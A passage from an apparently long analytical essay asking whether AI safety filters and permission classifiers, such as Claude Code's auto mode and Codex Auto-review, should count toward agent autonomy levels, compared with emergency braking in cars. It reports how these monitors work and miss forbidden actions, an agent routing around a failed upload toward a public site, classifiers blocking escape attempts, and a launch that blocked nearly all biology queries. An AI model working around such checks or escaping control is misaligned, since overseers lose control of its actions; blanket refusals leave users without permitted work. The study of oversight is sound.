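| Reavis | 0 to 5 | Who decides, and within what boundaries | "boundary enforcement layer" | Lowers, raises or leaves the level, depending on the starting point |
| *The AAM/5C Model* | 0 to 4 | What the system may do without a human | "reversibility invariant" | None alone, but may help meet the conditions for Level 4 |
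| Zheng and colleagues | C1 to C5 and A1 to A5 | Capability and permission | "mitigation mechanisms" | None on capability, but may raise permission |

### Matching the scales to the driving answers

No published work appears to compare an agent's guardrails with AEB or to argue explicitly that autonomy scales should exclude guardrails. Matching these scales to the three answers from driving is therefore an inference from the scales' definitions, and their authors may disagree.

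The nearest comparison comes from robotics. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that a guardrail should steer an agent back to safety instead of just refusing its actions, because refusing can itself be dangerous, as when an agent stops steering a car that is speeding towards an obstacle. They tested such guardrails in simulated driving and online shopping, and describe the ideal as "granting maximal autonomy to the task policy", the part of the system that pursues the goal. This suggests that a filter can leave an agent's autonomy largely intact, but they do not discuss autonomy levels. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) also likens guardrails to the safety mechanisms that override a robot's controller.

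*Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) mentions emergency braking, but its AI system performs the intervention instead of being subject to it. A language model watches a human driver, gives warnings, and takes over the controls if the driver goes too far beyond safe limits.

The definitions from Feng and colleagues and from interface come closest to SAE's approach, which excludes brief interventions because they don't change the human's role. But SAE excludes them explicitly, while these scales only use criteria that a filter doesn't affect. Neither scale has a clause that forbids developers from counting filters.

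ARC, the AI Agent Index and Singapore's framework are closer to the German approach of classifying interventions separately. They have no comparable levels for how much an intervention takes over, so they can record that an agent has a filter but not how strong the filter is. Zheng and colleagues also use two scales, but neither classifies interventions, and filters help determine the rating on one of them.

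Reavis and *The AAM/5C Model* include filters in their levels, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do at A.5 and Cihon and colleagues do for fixed limits. But including a filter is quite different from including AEB. On the US scale of 2013, AEB raised a car's level because a machine had taken over some of the driver's braking. The shop's filter takes over no work from the owner, who was not checking the emails. It is a machine that restricts another machine, so including it can lower an agent's level.

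## Whether a safety filter's intervention is momentary

SAE J3016 excludes automatic emergency braking (AEB) partly because it acts only for a moment. The same reasoning can apply to a safety filter only if the filter also acts for a moment, and not all filters do. A filter that refuses one action and lets the agent carry on closely resembles AEB. But when a filter hands the rest of the job to a weaker model, its intervention lasts until the job ends, even if it made the decision in a fraction of a second.

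### How filters act

Some classifiers stop an output while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe, which is a detector that uses little compute, monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe's score is a running average, so one odd word doesn't set it off. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier that uses more compute also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%.

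Suppose the system blocks any combined score above 0. A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 would give 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25, so the model would keep writing and the user would notice nothing. If the combined score were above 0, the system would cut off the rest of the output.

A gate checks an action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, a gate in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Fixed rules first allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A quick first stage either allows the action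 or flags it, and leans towards flagging. If the action is flagged, a second stage reasons through the same material and decides whether to block it. When an action is blocked, the agent is told why and looks for a safer approach.

A filter can also rewrite an action. The shop's card-number filter could delete the card numbers from the spreadsheet and let the email through. That would protect the customers, but the accountant would still not get the invoices.

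Other filters hand the work to someone or something else. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes classifiers that check every request to its Fable models, as well as the files and search results the models read. When a classifier flags a request about offensive hacking, for example, the system reruns it on a less capable model, Opus, and tells the user. The conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back, which may trigger the filter again because the flagged request is still in the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same lasting switch from Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to weaker models, as well as some requests that the system blocks outright.

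A safety filter can also pass the work to a person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the coding agent goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a testing environment, ends the task and alerts a human.

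Unlike all of these, a sandbox limits which files and network connections an agent can reach throughout a task, without judging each action on its merits. The programmer Simon Willison prefers sandboxes to AI classifiers because a sandbox restricts the agent deterministically, while a classifier may not give the same answer every time.

### The smallest change that keeps a system safe

Control engineers, who design the software that steers robots and other machines, have a precise version of the rewriting filter. It picks the action closest to the one proposed, as long as that action is safe. With slightly simplified symbols, the formula in *FAITH* (2026) is:

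*F*(*s*, *a*₀) = arg min ‖*a* − *a*₀‖² over all *a* in *A*, subject to *B*(*s*, *a*) ≤ 0

- *s* is the current state of the system, such as a robot's position.
- *a*₀ is the action the agent proposes.
- *A* is the set of actions available, and *a* is any one of them.
- ‖*a* − *a*₀‖² is the squared distance between an available action and the proposed one. Similar actions have a small distance.
- "arg min" means the action that makes this distance as small as possible.
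- *B* is a safety function. It is zero or negative for actions the filter allows and positive for the rest.
- *F* is the action the system carries out.

If engineers have chosen *B* correctly, a system that starts in the safe set stays there. When the proposed action is already allowed, it is itself the closest allowed action, so the filter leaves it unchanged, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

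Suppose a warehouse robot is driving towards a stopping line in front of a shelf, and it can slow down by 1 m/s every second. At a distance of *d* metres from the line, it can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2*d*) m/s. If *a* is the speed the agent commands, then *B*(*s*, *a*) = *a* − √(2*d*). The agent commands 1.6 m/s the whole way.

Two metres from the line, the limit is √4 = 2 m/s, so the filter passes the 1.6 m/s command. It first intervenes at 1.28 m, where the limit is √(2 × 1.28) = 1.6 m/s, and then reduces every command until the robot stops. At half a metre, for example, the limit is √1 = 1 m/s, so the filter commands 1 m/s instead of 1.6. The intervention looks momentary, since it lasts 1.6 seconds if the robot responds without delay.

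But if the agent keeps requesting 1.6 m/s, the filter will hold the robot at the line indefinitely. Each correction is the smallest one that keeps the robot safe, but together they leave it stopped in front of a shelf. *FAITH* lists this kind of problem among the method's limits, because the smallest change to an action may not be the best one for the task.

The formula also gives no answer when no action is safe. If someone steps out when the robot is too close to stop, *B* is positive for every action in *A*. AEB still brakes in this situation to make the collision less severe.

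*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) distinguishes filters that adjust an agent's action from those that replace it with one from a separate fallback controller. A replacement may be further from the action the agent chose, but the filter doesn't have to search for the nearest safe action.

The formula is hard to apply to an agent that sends emails or runs commands, because it needs a distance between actions. The distance between two speeds is easy to calculate, but it is not obvious how far an email with the wrong attachment is from one with the right attachment, or from no email at all. This may be one reason gates like Claude Code's refuse an action instead of adjusting it.

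### What "momentary" can mean

*Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on driver assistance in motorsport, describes a safety filter that monitors continuously but intervenes only when necessary. "Momentary" might refer to how often a filter checks, how often it changes something, or how long each change lasts, and these measures can give very different answers.

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions to reorganise a company's records. A filter checks all 400 and blocks 2 of them (0.5%), the 120th and the 310th.

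Those two figures don't show how long the changes last. If the filter refuses each action and lets the agent choose another, it has controlled two actions. If it hands the task to a weaker model at the first block, that model redoes the 120th action and carries out the remaining 280, so the hand-off affects 281 actions, or 70% of the task, although the filter may have intervened only once. If the filter ends the task at the first block, those 281 actions never happen.

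AEB also checks constantly but rarely acts. If it assesses the road 20 times a second, it makes 72,000 assessments in an hour. A 2.5-second intervention spans 50 of them, after which the driver has full control of the speed again.

SAE's exclusion depends on how the braking ends, not how often it happens. Anti-lock brakes might act at every junction on an icy morning, and SAE would still call each intervention momentary. Lane keeping assistance might nudge a car many times on a winding road, yet SAE's *Driver-Vehicle Interface Considerations for Lane Keeping Assistance Systems* (2024) describes it as working through "momentary interventions." An emergency-stop system, by contrast, may act only once in the life of a car and then drive it for 25 seconds. A low block rate is therefore not enough to show that a filter is like AEB.

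### Applying SAE's test to filters

SAE wrote J3016's "between and across external events" test for roads, where the events are things like bends and lorries, so applying it to AI agents requires a different definition of an event. An event could reasonably be anything in the agent's surroundings that calls for a response, such as a customer's reply, an error message or a change to a web page. A filter is then sustained if it does part of the agent's work between events, responds when one occurs, and keeps working afterwards.

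| Kind of filter | Between interventions | When it intervenes | How long the change lasts | Momentary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that stops an output | Leaves the writing to the model | Cuts off the output | The rest of that output | Yes |
| Gate on tool calls | Leaves the choice of action to the agent | Refuses one action | One action | Yes |
| Filter that rewrites actions | Passes safe actions unchanged | Substitutes a safe action | One action, or as long as the agent pushes against the limit | Usually |
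| Hand-off to another model | Leaves the work to the first model | Gives the work to the second model | The rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back | No |
| Hand-off to a person | Leaves the agent to work | Pauses the agent and asks for a decision | At least until the person responds | No |
| Sandbox | Restricts what the agent can reach | Does the same | The whole task | No |

A gate that checks every action is still not a sustained system, because it leaves permitted actions unchanged and never decides what the agent should do next. The output classifier is a slightly harder case, since it can remove most of a long answer. But it writes none of the answer, and the model can respond normally to the next request.

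When a classifier hands the task to a second model, the classifier's decision is momentary, but the second model keeps working. It reads replies, deals with errors and chooses the next step, so it does the agent's work both between and across events. The nearest equivalent in a car would be an emergency brake that switched on a different automated driving system for the rest of the journey, and that whole arrangement would not be AEB. An autonomy scale could exclude the classifier, but it would have to grade the second model like any other agent.

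The sandbox also isn't "sustained" in SAE's sense, because it does none of the agent's work even though it is always in force. It is more like the fenced-off course of an airport shuttle than a system on board the vehicle. J3016 takes such restrictions into account, since a limit on where a feature can operate separates Level 4 from Level 5. The case for counting a standing limit when setting an agent's level is therefore stronger than the case for counting a filter that occasionally blocks an action.

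### How often deployed classifiers intervene

Published figures show that classifiers generally intervene rarely, but their developers count different things. The figures below all come from Anthropic and concern its own products.

| System | How often it intervenes | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Extra refusals in 0.38% of conversations | 23.7% more computing |
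| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | 0.05% of queries | About 1% more computing |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 0.4% of harmless actions | A small number of extra tokens per action |
| Fable 5 at launch (June 2026) | Under 5% of sessions | – |

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) based its 0.38% on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues tested the newer system in a shadow deployment, running it on live traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 to see what it would flag. Out of every 10,000 queries, the probe passed about 550 to the second stage, and the system flagged 5. The other 545 or so were checked more closely but not flagged.

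Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That figure probably overstates the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a system of the older design themselves, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The reduction in computing is much clearer. The older design added 23.7% to the computing required, and the new system adds 3.5% of that amount, or about 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's estimate of about 1%.

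The auto mode figure comes from 10,000 actions that Claude Code took for Anthropic's staff. The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the full system let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.

Even a 0.4% rate of false blocks adds up over a long task. An agent that takes 400 harmless actions would face 400 × 0.004 = 1.6 false blocks on average, close to the two in the earlier illustration. If false blocks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.996⁴⁰⁰, or about 80%.

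Blocks seem to interrupt actual sessions less often. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, justified or not. At a rate of 0.4% per action, the chance of at least one block would reach 10% after only 26 actions. Gusto's sessions may be short, or the classifier may have improved since the first test. Either way, a developer could truthfully describe the same filter as blocking one action in 250 or as interrupting most long tasks.

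### When repeated blocks steer a whole task

A series of short interventions can amount to a lasting one, as Fable 5 shows. Anthropic reported at launch that the model's classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. But *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

An average trigger rate can hide how often a filter affects particular users. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 users are biologists, and the filter triggers in all of their sessions and nobody else's. If everyone has the same number of sessions, the filter triggers in 4% of them. It in effect stops the 40 biologists from using the model for biology, while the other 960 users never encounter it.

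An update in August 2026 cut biology hand-offs by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. The model still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic accepts that professional biologists cannot yet use it for research. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model to approved organisations as Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the current versions of the two products still share a model and differ in their safeguards. A customer who picks one of them is therefore choosing a standing limit, even though the classifier enforces it one request at a time.

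Every filter enforces a rule that always applies, but it is a standing limit only if the rule takes away part of the agent's job. The shop's filter never allows card numbers to leave, and the agent loses nothing because sending invoices doesn't require anyone's card number. AEB is similar, because no ordinary journey requires hitting the car in front. The same filter can be a momentary backstop for one task and a permanent restriction on another, as with a ban on virology, which doesn't affect a bookkeeper but removes most of a virologist's work. A developer therefore cannot tell which it is from the length of each block.

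Claude Code's limits on repeated blocks help distinguish isolated blocks from a continuing conflict with a rule. The system brings in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. If false blocks were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, the chance that any three given harmless actions would all be blocked would be 0.004³, or about 1 in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore probably mean that the agent's current approach keeps breaking a rule. Reaching twenty through false blocks alone would take about 20 / 0.004 = 5,000 harmless actions on average.

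SAE's definition of "sustained" sets no comparable count. If a driver lets go of the wheel and lane keeping assistance steers the car back from one line and then the other for a mile, each correction is brief, but together they provide much of the steering. SAE can still keep the system at Level 0 because the feature's engineers designed it for accidental lane departures, not for hands-off driving. That reasoning is less convincing for a safety filter whose developer expects it to block the same kind of request every time.

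### When the agent tries another route

After AEB stops a car, the driver normally resumes the same journey once the obstacle has gone. After a safety filter blocks an agent's proposed action, the agent cannot simply resume, because the action itself was the problem. It still has its goal, so it takes the refusal into account and tries something else.

Developers often want an agent to try another route after a block. The shop's agent searches the folder again and finds the invoices. Claude Code's refusals include an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. But a new route can create a new hazard. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that and asked the user what to do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations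 and internal use* (2026) also describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction, though those found so far had minimal real-world impact.

Suppose that in the 400-action example the agent gets past the first block with one replacement action, but spends 60 actions on a different approach after the second block. The filter controls two actions, or 0.5% of the task. Another 61 actions, about 15%, happen only because of the blocks.

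SAE's approach favours the smaller number, because it doesn't count lasting effects as part of the intervention. If an emergency stop leaves a driver shaken and they take the next ten miles slowly, those miles aren't included. By the same reasoning, a filter's block ends as soon as the agent is free to choose its next action.

The comparison is weaker here because a filter's block can end before the danger has passed. With AEB, the hazard and the intervention end at about the same time, but a blocked agent may still be looking for another way to do what the filter blocked. Control has then returned to the source of the hazard, so the next check matters more than it would for a driver who has just been frightened.

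Engineers already treat the return of control as a design problem. *Physical AI* calls for rules on when a filter should give control back, so that it doesn't do so too early or switch back and forth too often. A similar problem arises in cars that partly drive themselves. In *SAE Level 2 ADAS Performance in Specific Crash-Imminent Scenarios*, Beale, Kefauver and colleagues (2026) tested four vehicles with Level 2 features and found that each passed control differently between its cruise system and its active safety systems when it was about to hit a vehicle ahead.

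## Whether an intervening system changes what the human does

SAE's second reason for excluding automatic emergency braking (AEB) is that it does not change the role the driver has by design. ISO/SAE (2021), the version of the 2021 text that SAE published with ISO, gives the example of a driver who switches on adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road. This driver still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

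A system's instructions usually show whether it changes the human's designed role. Learning whether people behave differently once they have the system takes observation, and traffic psychologists have studied such changes, which they call behavioural adaptation, since the 1980s. They worry that drivers who feel safer will offset the added safety by driving faster, following more closely or paying less attention.

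### How drivers respond to systems that step in

The best-known evidence concerns anti-lock brakes. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?*, followed a Munich taxi fleet in which only some cars had them. Over three years the fleet had 747 accidents, and the cars with anti-lock brakes had no fewer than their share. Observers posing as passengers on 113 rides found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply, held their lanes less accurately and got into more conflicts with other traffic.

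*An Investigation of Behavioural Adaptation to Airbags and Antilock Brakes Among Taxi Drivers* (Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo, 1997) reports a similar result from observing 213 taxis on an airport route in Oslo. Taxis with anti-lock brakes left a shorter time gap to the vehicle ahead. Airbags made no significant difference, which fits the idea that drivers adapt to things they can feel working. But the study compared existing taxis, so drivers who already followed closely may have been more likely to have the newer cars.

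Taxi drivers are not typical drivers, and crash records for ordinary cars give a more mixed picture. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), a study for the US road-safety regulator, found that anti-lock brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13%, but fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9%. Crashes of all severities fell by 6% for cars. Riskier driving could explain the rise in run-off-road crashes, but so could the steering control that anti-lock brakes preserve. A driver who swerves in panic with locked wheels slides straight on, while one with anti-lock brakes goes where the wheels point, which may be off the road.

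The evidence on electronic stability control (ESC) relies more on drivers' own reports. Rudin-Brown, Jenkins and colleagues (2009), in *Could ESC (Electronic Stability Control) Change the Way We Drive?*, telephoned 1,017 Canadians whose cars had ESC. Among those who knew they had it, 23% reported lasting changes in how they drove. Even so, Høye (2011), in *The Effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on Crashes*, combined 12 studies and estimated that ESC prevents about 40% of crashes involving loss of control, but thought the true figure was probably somewhat lower.

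The most useful American trial of collision warnings, reported in *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems* (Sayer and colleagues, 2011), lent 108 drivers cars that warned but did not brake. Each driver had the car for 40 days, with the warnings silent for the first 12. Once the warnings were on, drivers took on no more phone calls, meals or other distractions, but the share of their following time spent within a second of the car ahead rose slightly, from 21% to 24%. *Driving With a Partially Autonomous Forward Collision Warning System* (Muhrer, Reinprecht and Vollrath, 2012) describes a simulator study of 30 people, half of whom had a system that also braked. The drivers with the system had fewer collisions and did not turn to a secondary task any more often.

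The null results come mostly from studies of AEB and its warnings, while the clearest signs of adaptation come from studies of anti-lock brakes. This makes sense if adaptation depends on experience, because a driver can feel anti-lock brakes working on an icy morning but may go years without an emergency stop. The pattern also gives some support to Inagaki's doubt that drivers would come to rely on an intervention lasting a few seconds. A simulator session or a 40-day loan is too short to rule out slow changes. Crash statistics are more reassuring, since the estimated 49% fall in crashes into the vehicle ahead comes from real drivers and already includes the effect of any carelessness that AEB has encouraged.

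None of this affects SAE's claim as worded, because the Oslo taxi drivers who followed too closely still had the same role as other drivers. Some AI agent filters, however, come with new instructions for the human.

### Classifiers that approve actions in the user's place

Coding agents write software and run commands on a developer's computer. The traditional safeguard is a permission prompt, in which the agent stops, shows the developer a proposed action and waits for a yes or no. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's manual mode requires approval for almost everything except reading files. In auto mode, a classifier "reviews actions instead of you". Anthropic's engineers describe the classifier as "a substitute for a human approver".

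In auto mode, the user's rules apply first and can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. After that, only riskier actions, such as shell commands, reach the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, the user can find it in a list and manually approve a retry.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an equivalent called Auto-review. Codex works inside a sandbox and needs approval only to act outside it, such as by reaching a website or editing a file elsewhere on the computer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that these requests go to a second agent instead of a person. This reviewer reads the conversation and the proposed action, can make read-only checks, and gives a reason for its decision. If the reviewer refuses, Codex must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user.

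*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a developer under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused 7. Codex found another route in 4 of the 7 refused cases, so it stopped for a person 3 times instead of 720.

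Qwen Code, a coding agent that runs on Alibaba's Qwen models, has a similar checker. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to asking the user, a language model that reviews actions and that the user may have little or no control over.

### How reliable the substitutes are

Developers' own tests of these classifiers are much more favourable than the main independent test. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code the same 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. They recorded every action that reached each product's checker and compared the checker's decisions with a list of what the agent was allowed to touch.

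| Checker | Test | Forbidden or dangerous actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic, dangerous commands | 11% | – |
| Claude Code | Yang and colleagues | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | Trębacz and colleagues, invented cases of overreach | 9.7% | 0.9% of actions that users had approved |
| Codex | Yang and colleagues | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
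| Qwen Code | Yang and colleagues | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

On the independent test, none of the three checkers blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The samples are small, and each checker judged only its own agent's actions, so we can't use the figures to tell which product is best.

The test was also hard because, for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule that forbade them appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, a developer asks the agent to delete old files for a range of project tickets but doesn't mention that some of the files belong to a colleague. The agent proposes deleting the colleague's files too, and the checker approves the deletion. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request specifying which files the agent could touch, and whose. When the checkers judged the same actions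 again, they approved between 8% and 26% of the forbidden ones and blocked only 2% or 3% of the permitted ones.

This result is evidence against treating the classifier as a like-for-like replacement. The developer who wrote the request may well know that a colleague's files are off limits, and might remember it on seeing the delete command, but the classifier can't use that information unless someone has supplied it. Anthropic found a related weakness in its own product. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said, such as "clean up the PR", as consent to an action the user had not named.

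When a classifier takes over approval, therefore, the user has to put their knowledge into the request instead. Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, and none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action. The user still has to set limits beforehand, but no longer has to judge each action as it comes up.

### What users do with approval requests

The fair comparison is with the people who answer the prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of them, up from the 93% its engineers reported earlier. That figure proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of prompts if only one in 200 were dangerous. It is more telling that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, so they do exercise judgement when the question seems worth it.

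To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), regardless of how long the session had run. The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful. But that does not easily explain the decline within a session, since the environment was artificial from the start.

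Developers' own accounts also suggest that they don't always read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about these requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee objected that reading requests defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

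A larger survey, of 203 developers in August and September 2026, distinguished reviewing an agent's code from reviewing its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. The survey cannot explain why, but perhaps people who give agents more freedom also run into more trouble.

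People who don't review each approval carefully may still watch what the agent does. In the same survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, usually because it had misunderstood the task or was changing too much. Salerno and colleagues found that 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop agents, and 52.3% check the result at the end.

Usage records show a similar move from approving to watching. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%, as The Decoder reported. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, according to a repost of the study, The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). This rise is evidence against the idea that experienced users have simply stopped paying attention, though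 it is too small to make up for all the approvals that stopped.

People outside software seem only slightly more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. In a second group, a model first let 8 harmless actions through and sent the other 10, including all 7 unwanted ones, to the participant. That group blocked 53.9%. Both figures measure human decisions, because participants decided on every unwanted action in both groups. Reducing the prompts from 18 to 10 evidently didn't make people much better at answering the remaining ones.

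Yan's third group wrote rules in advance for whole categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They could allow a category, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time. Allowing or forbidding a category would have spared them from reviewing each action, but they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that the assistant asked about.

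None of this would be a problem for SAE's approach. A developer who clicks "yes" without reading is like a driver who neglects the road with cruise control on. The developer's role is still to approve actions, because manual mode is designed for that.

### One classifier in two designs

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to delete old test files, and the agent proposes a command that would also delete a colleague's work. A software company could connect the same classifier to this agent in two ways.

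In the backstop design, the agent shows the command to the developer, who approves or refuses it. The classifier then checks approved commands and can still block them. In the replacement design, the command goes straight to the classifier, and the developer hears about it only if something goes wrong.

| | Backstop design | Replacement design |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer is supposed to do | Judge every command that needs approval | Set the task and its limits, and respond if the agent gets stuck |
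| If the developer leaves the room | The agent waits at the next prompt | The agent carries on |
| If the classifier wrongly approves | The developer has already had a chance to refuse | The command runs |
| If the classifier is switched off | The developer's instructions stay the same | Nobody reviews the command unless prompts return |

The backstop design closely matches AEB. The developer has to judge each command with or without the classifier, so the designed role doesn't change and SAE's reason for exclusion applies. That reason doesn't apply to the replacement design, because the developer no longer has a duty to approve commands. The classifier's decisions are equally brief in both designs, so their brevity can't determine whether an autonomy scale should exclude it.

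The shop owner's card-number filter belongs with the backstop design, even though she approves nothing, because it didn't relieve her of any duty. If she had been reading every email before it went out and the filter had let her stop, it would have changed her role.

Pure backstops are less common in coding agents than replacements, but parts of existing products work this way. In Claude Code, a user can write rules that forbid particular commands, and these apply in every permission mode, including the manual one. Codex comes even closer to a pure backstop when its reviewer, a classifier, refuses an action and the user approves that exact action for one retry. The reviewer checks the action again, taking the user's approval into account, and may still refuse it, so the retry needs approval from both.

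Anthropic's test with the 1,053 testers lets us estimate how much protection the human adds. The classifier alone blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed, so a backstop design, in which either one can stop a command, would have caught 943 (89.6%).

On these figures, keeping the human adds only half a percentage point of protection. The difference may still matter to an autonomy scale, because the gain depends on who is approving. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but an attentive developer who caught half would reduce the misses to 58. In tests like Yang and colleagues', where the user knows something that the classifier doesn't, the human could add much more. Anthropic itself advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

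The estimate also assumes that people behave the same with or without a classifier, and the driving studies give some reason to doubt that. A developer who knows that a classifier will check every command may stop reading them. Nobody seems to have tested this on coding agents. In Yan's study, participants who reviewed actions a model had already sorted approved 46% of the unwanted ones, compared with 40% for those who saw everything. The difference is consistent with sorting making people complacent, but it is small, and Yan tested each group against the rule-writers rather than against each other.

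SAE's levels describe the person's job, not how safe the car is. A developer has to stay at the keyboard in the backstop design but not in the replacement design, regardless of how likely each design is to catch a bad command.

### Whether the permission setting changes the role, not the filter

Someone who favors excluding all filters can reasonably reply that the replacement design both adds a classifier and removes the prompts. The developer's role changes because the prompts are removed, which is a change to a permission setting. The classifier only checks whether an action is safe, as it does in the backstop design. On this view, an autonomy scale should grade the permission setting and exclude the filter.

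OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant," meaning that the agent gets no new access to files or networks. That is true, but replacing a human reviewer with Auto-review still changes the human's role.

Varying the setting and the filter separately would test the reply. Claude Code has a mode for three of the four combinations.

| | No classifier | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
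| The user approves actions | Manual mode | The backstop design |
| The user does not approve actions | Bypass mode | Auto mode |

Bypass mode turns off nearly all prompts and safety checks, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments. A user who switches from manual mode to bypass mode no longer has a duty to approve actions, even though no classifier is involved. That duty depends on the mode, so adding a classifier doesn't remove it in manual mode or restore it in bypass mode.

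Project files provide a second piece of evidence. In manual mode, the user has to approve the agent's edits to them. In auto mode, most of these edits skip both the prompt and the classifier. The user has lost a duty that the filter never took over, so the filter cannot be what removed it. (Codex is tidier in this respect, since its reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise have gone to a person.)

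The reply therefore passes the test, at least as an account of which component does what. A classifier by itself doesn't make someone an approver or relieve them of the job. But this supports the SAE argument less than it seems to. One could also say of the imaginary car that brakes for red lights that the manual changed the driver's role and the brakes did not. Yet SAE assigns levels to features as their makers design them to be used, and the instruction to leave red lights to the car is part of the design. Auto mode is likewise a single feature, and Anthropic included the classifier in it so that users could stop approving.

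The setting and the filter are also harder to separate in practice than in the table. If auto mode is unavailable, the session starts in manual mode. If the classifier blocks too many actions, the prompts return until the user approves the action in question. The filter can therefore change the setting during a session, whereas AEB does not change what the driver is asked to do.

The classifier also creates some work for people. By default it treats only the project folder and the online repositories already linked to it as trusted, so someone has to specify which other servers and services belong to the company. A limit stated in conversation, such as "don't push", applies only while the message stays in the part of the transcript that the classifier reads, so a user who wants a firm guarantee has to write a rule. Drivers have no comparable work to do for AEB, because they don't have to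 specify which obstacles it should brake for.

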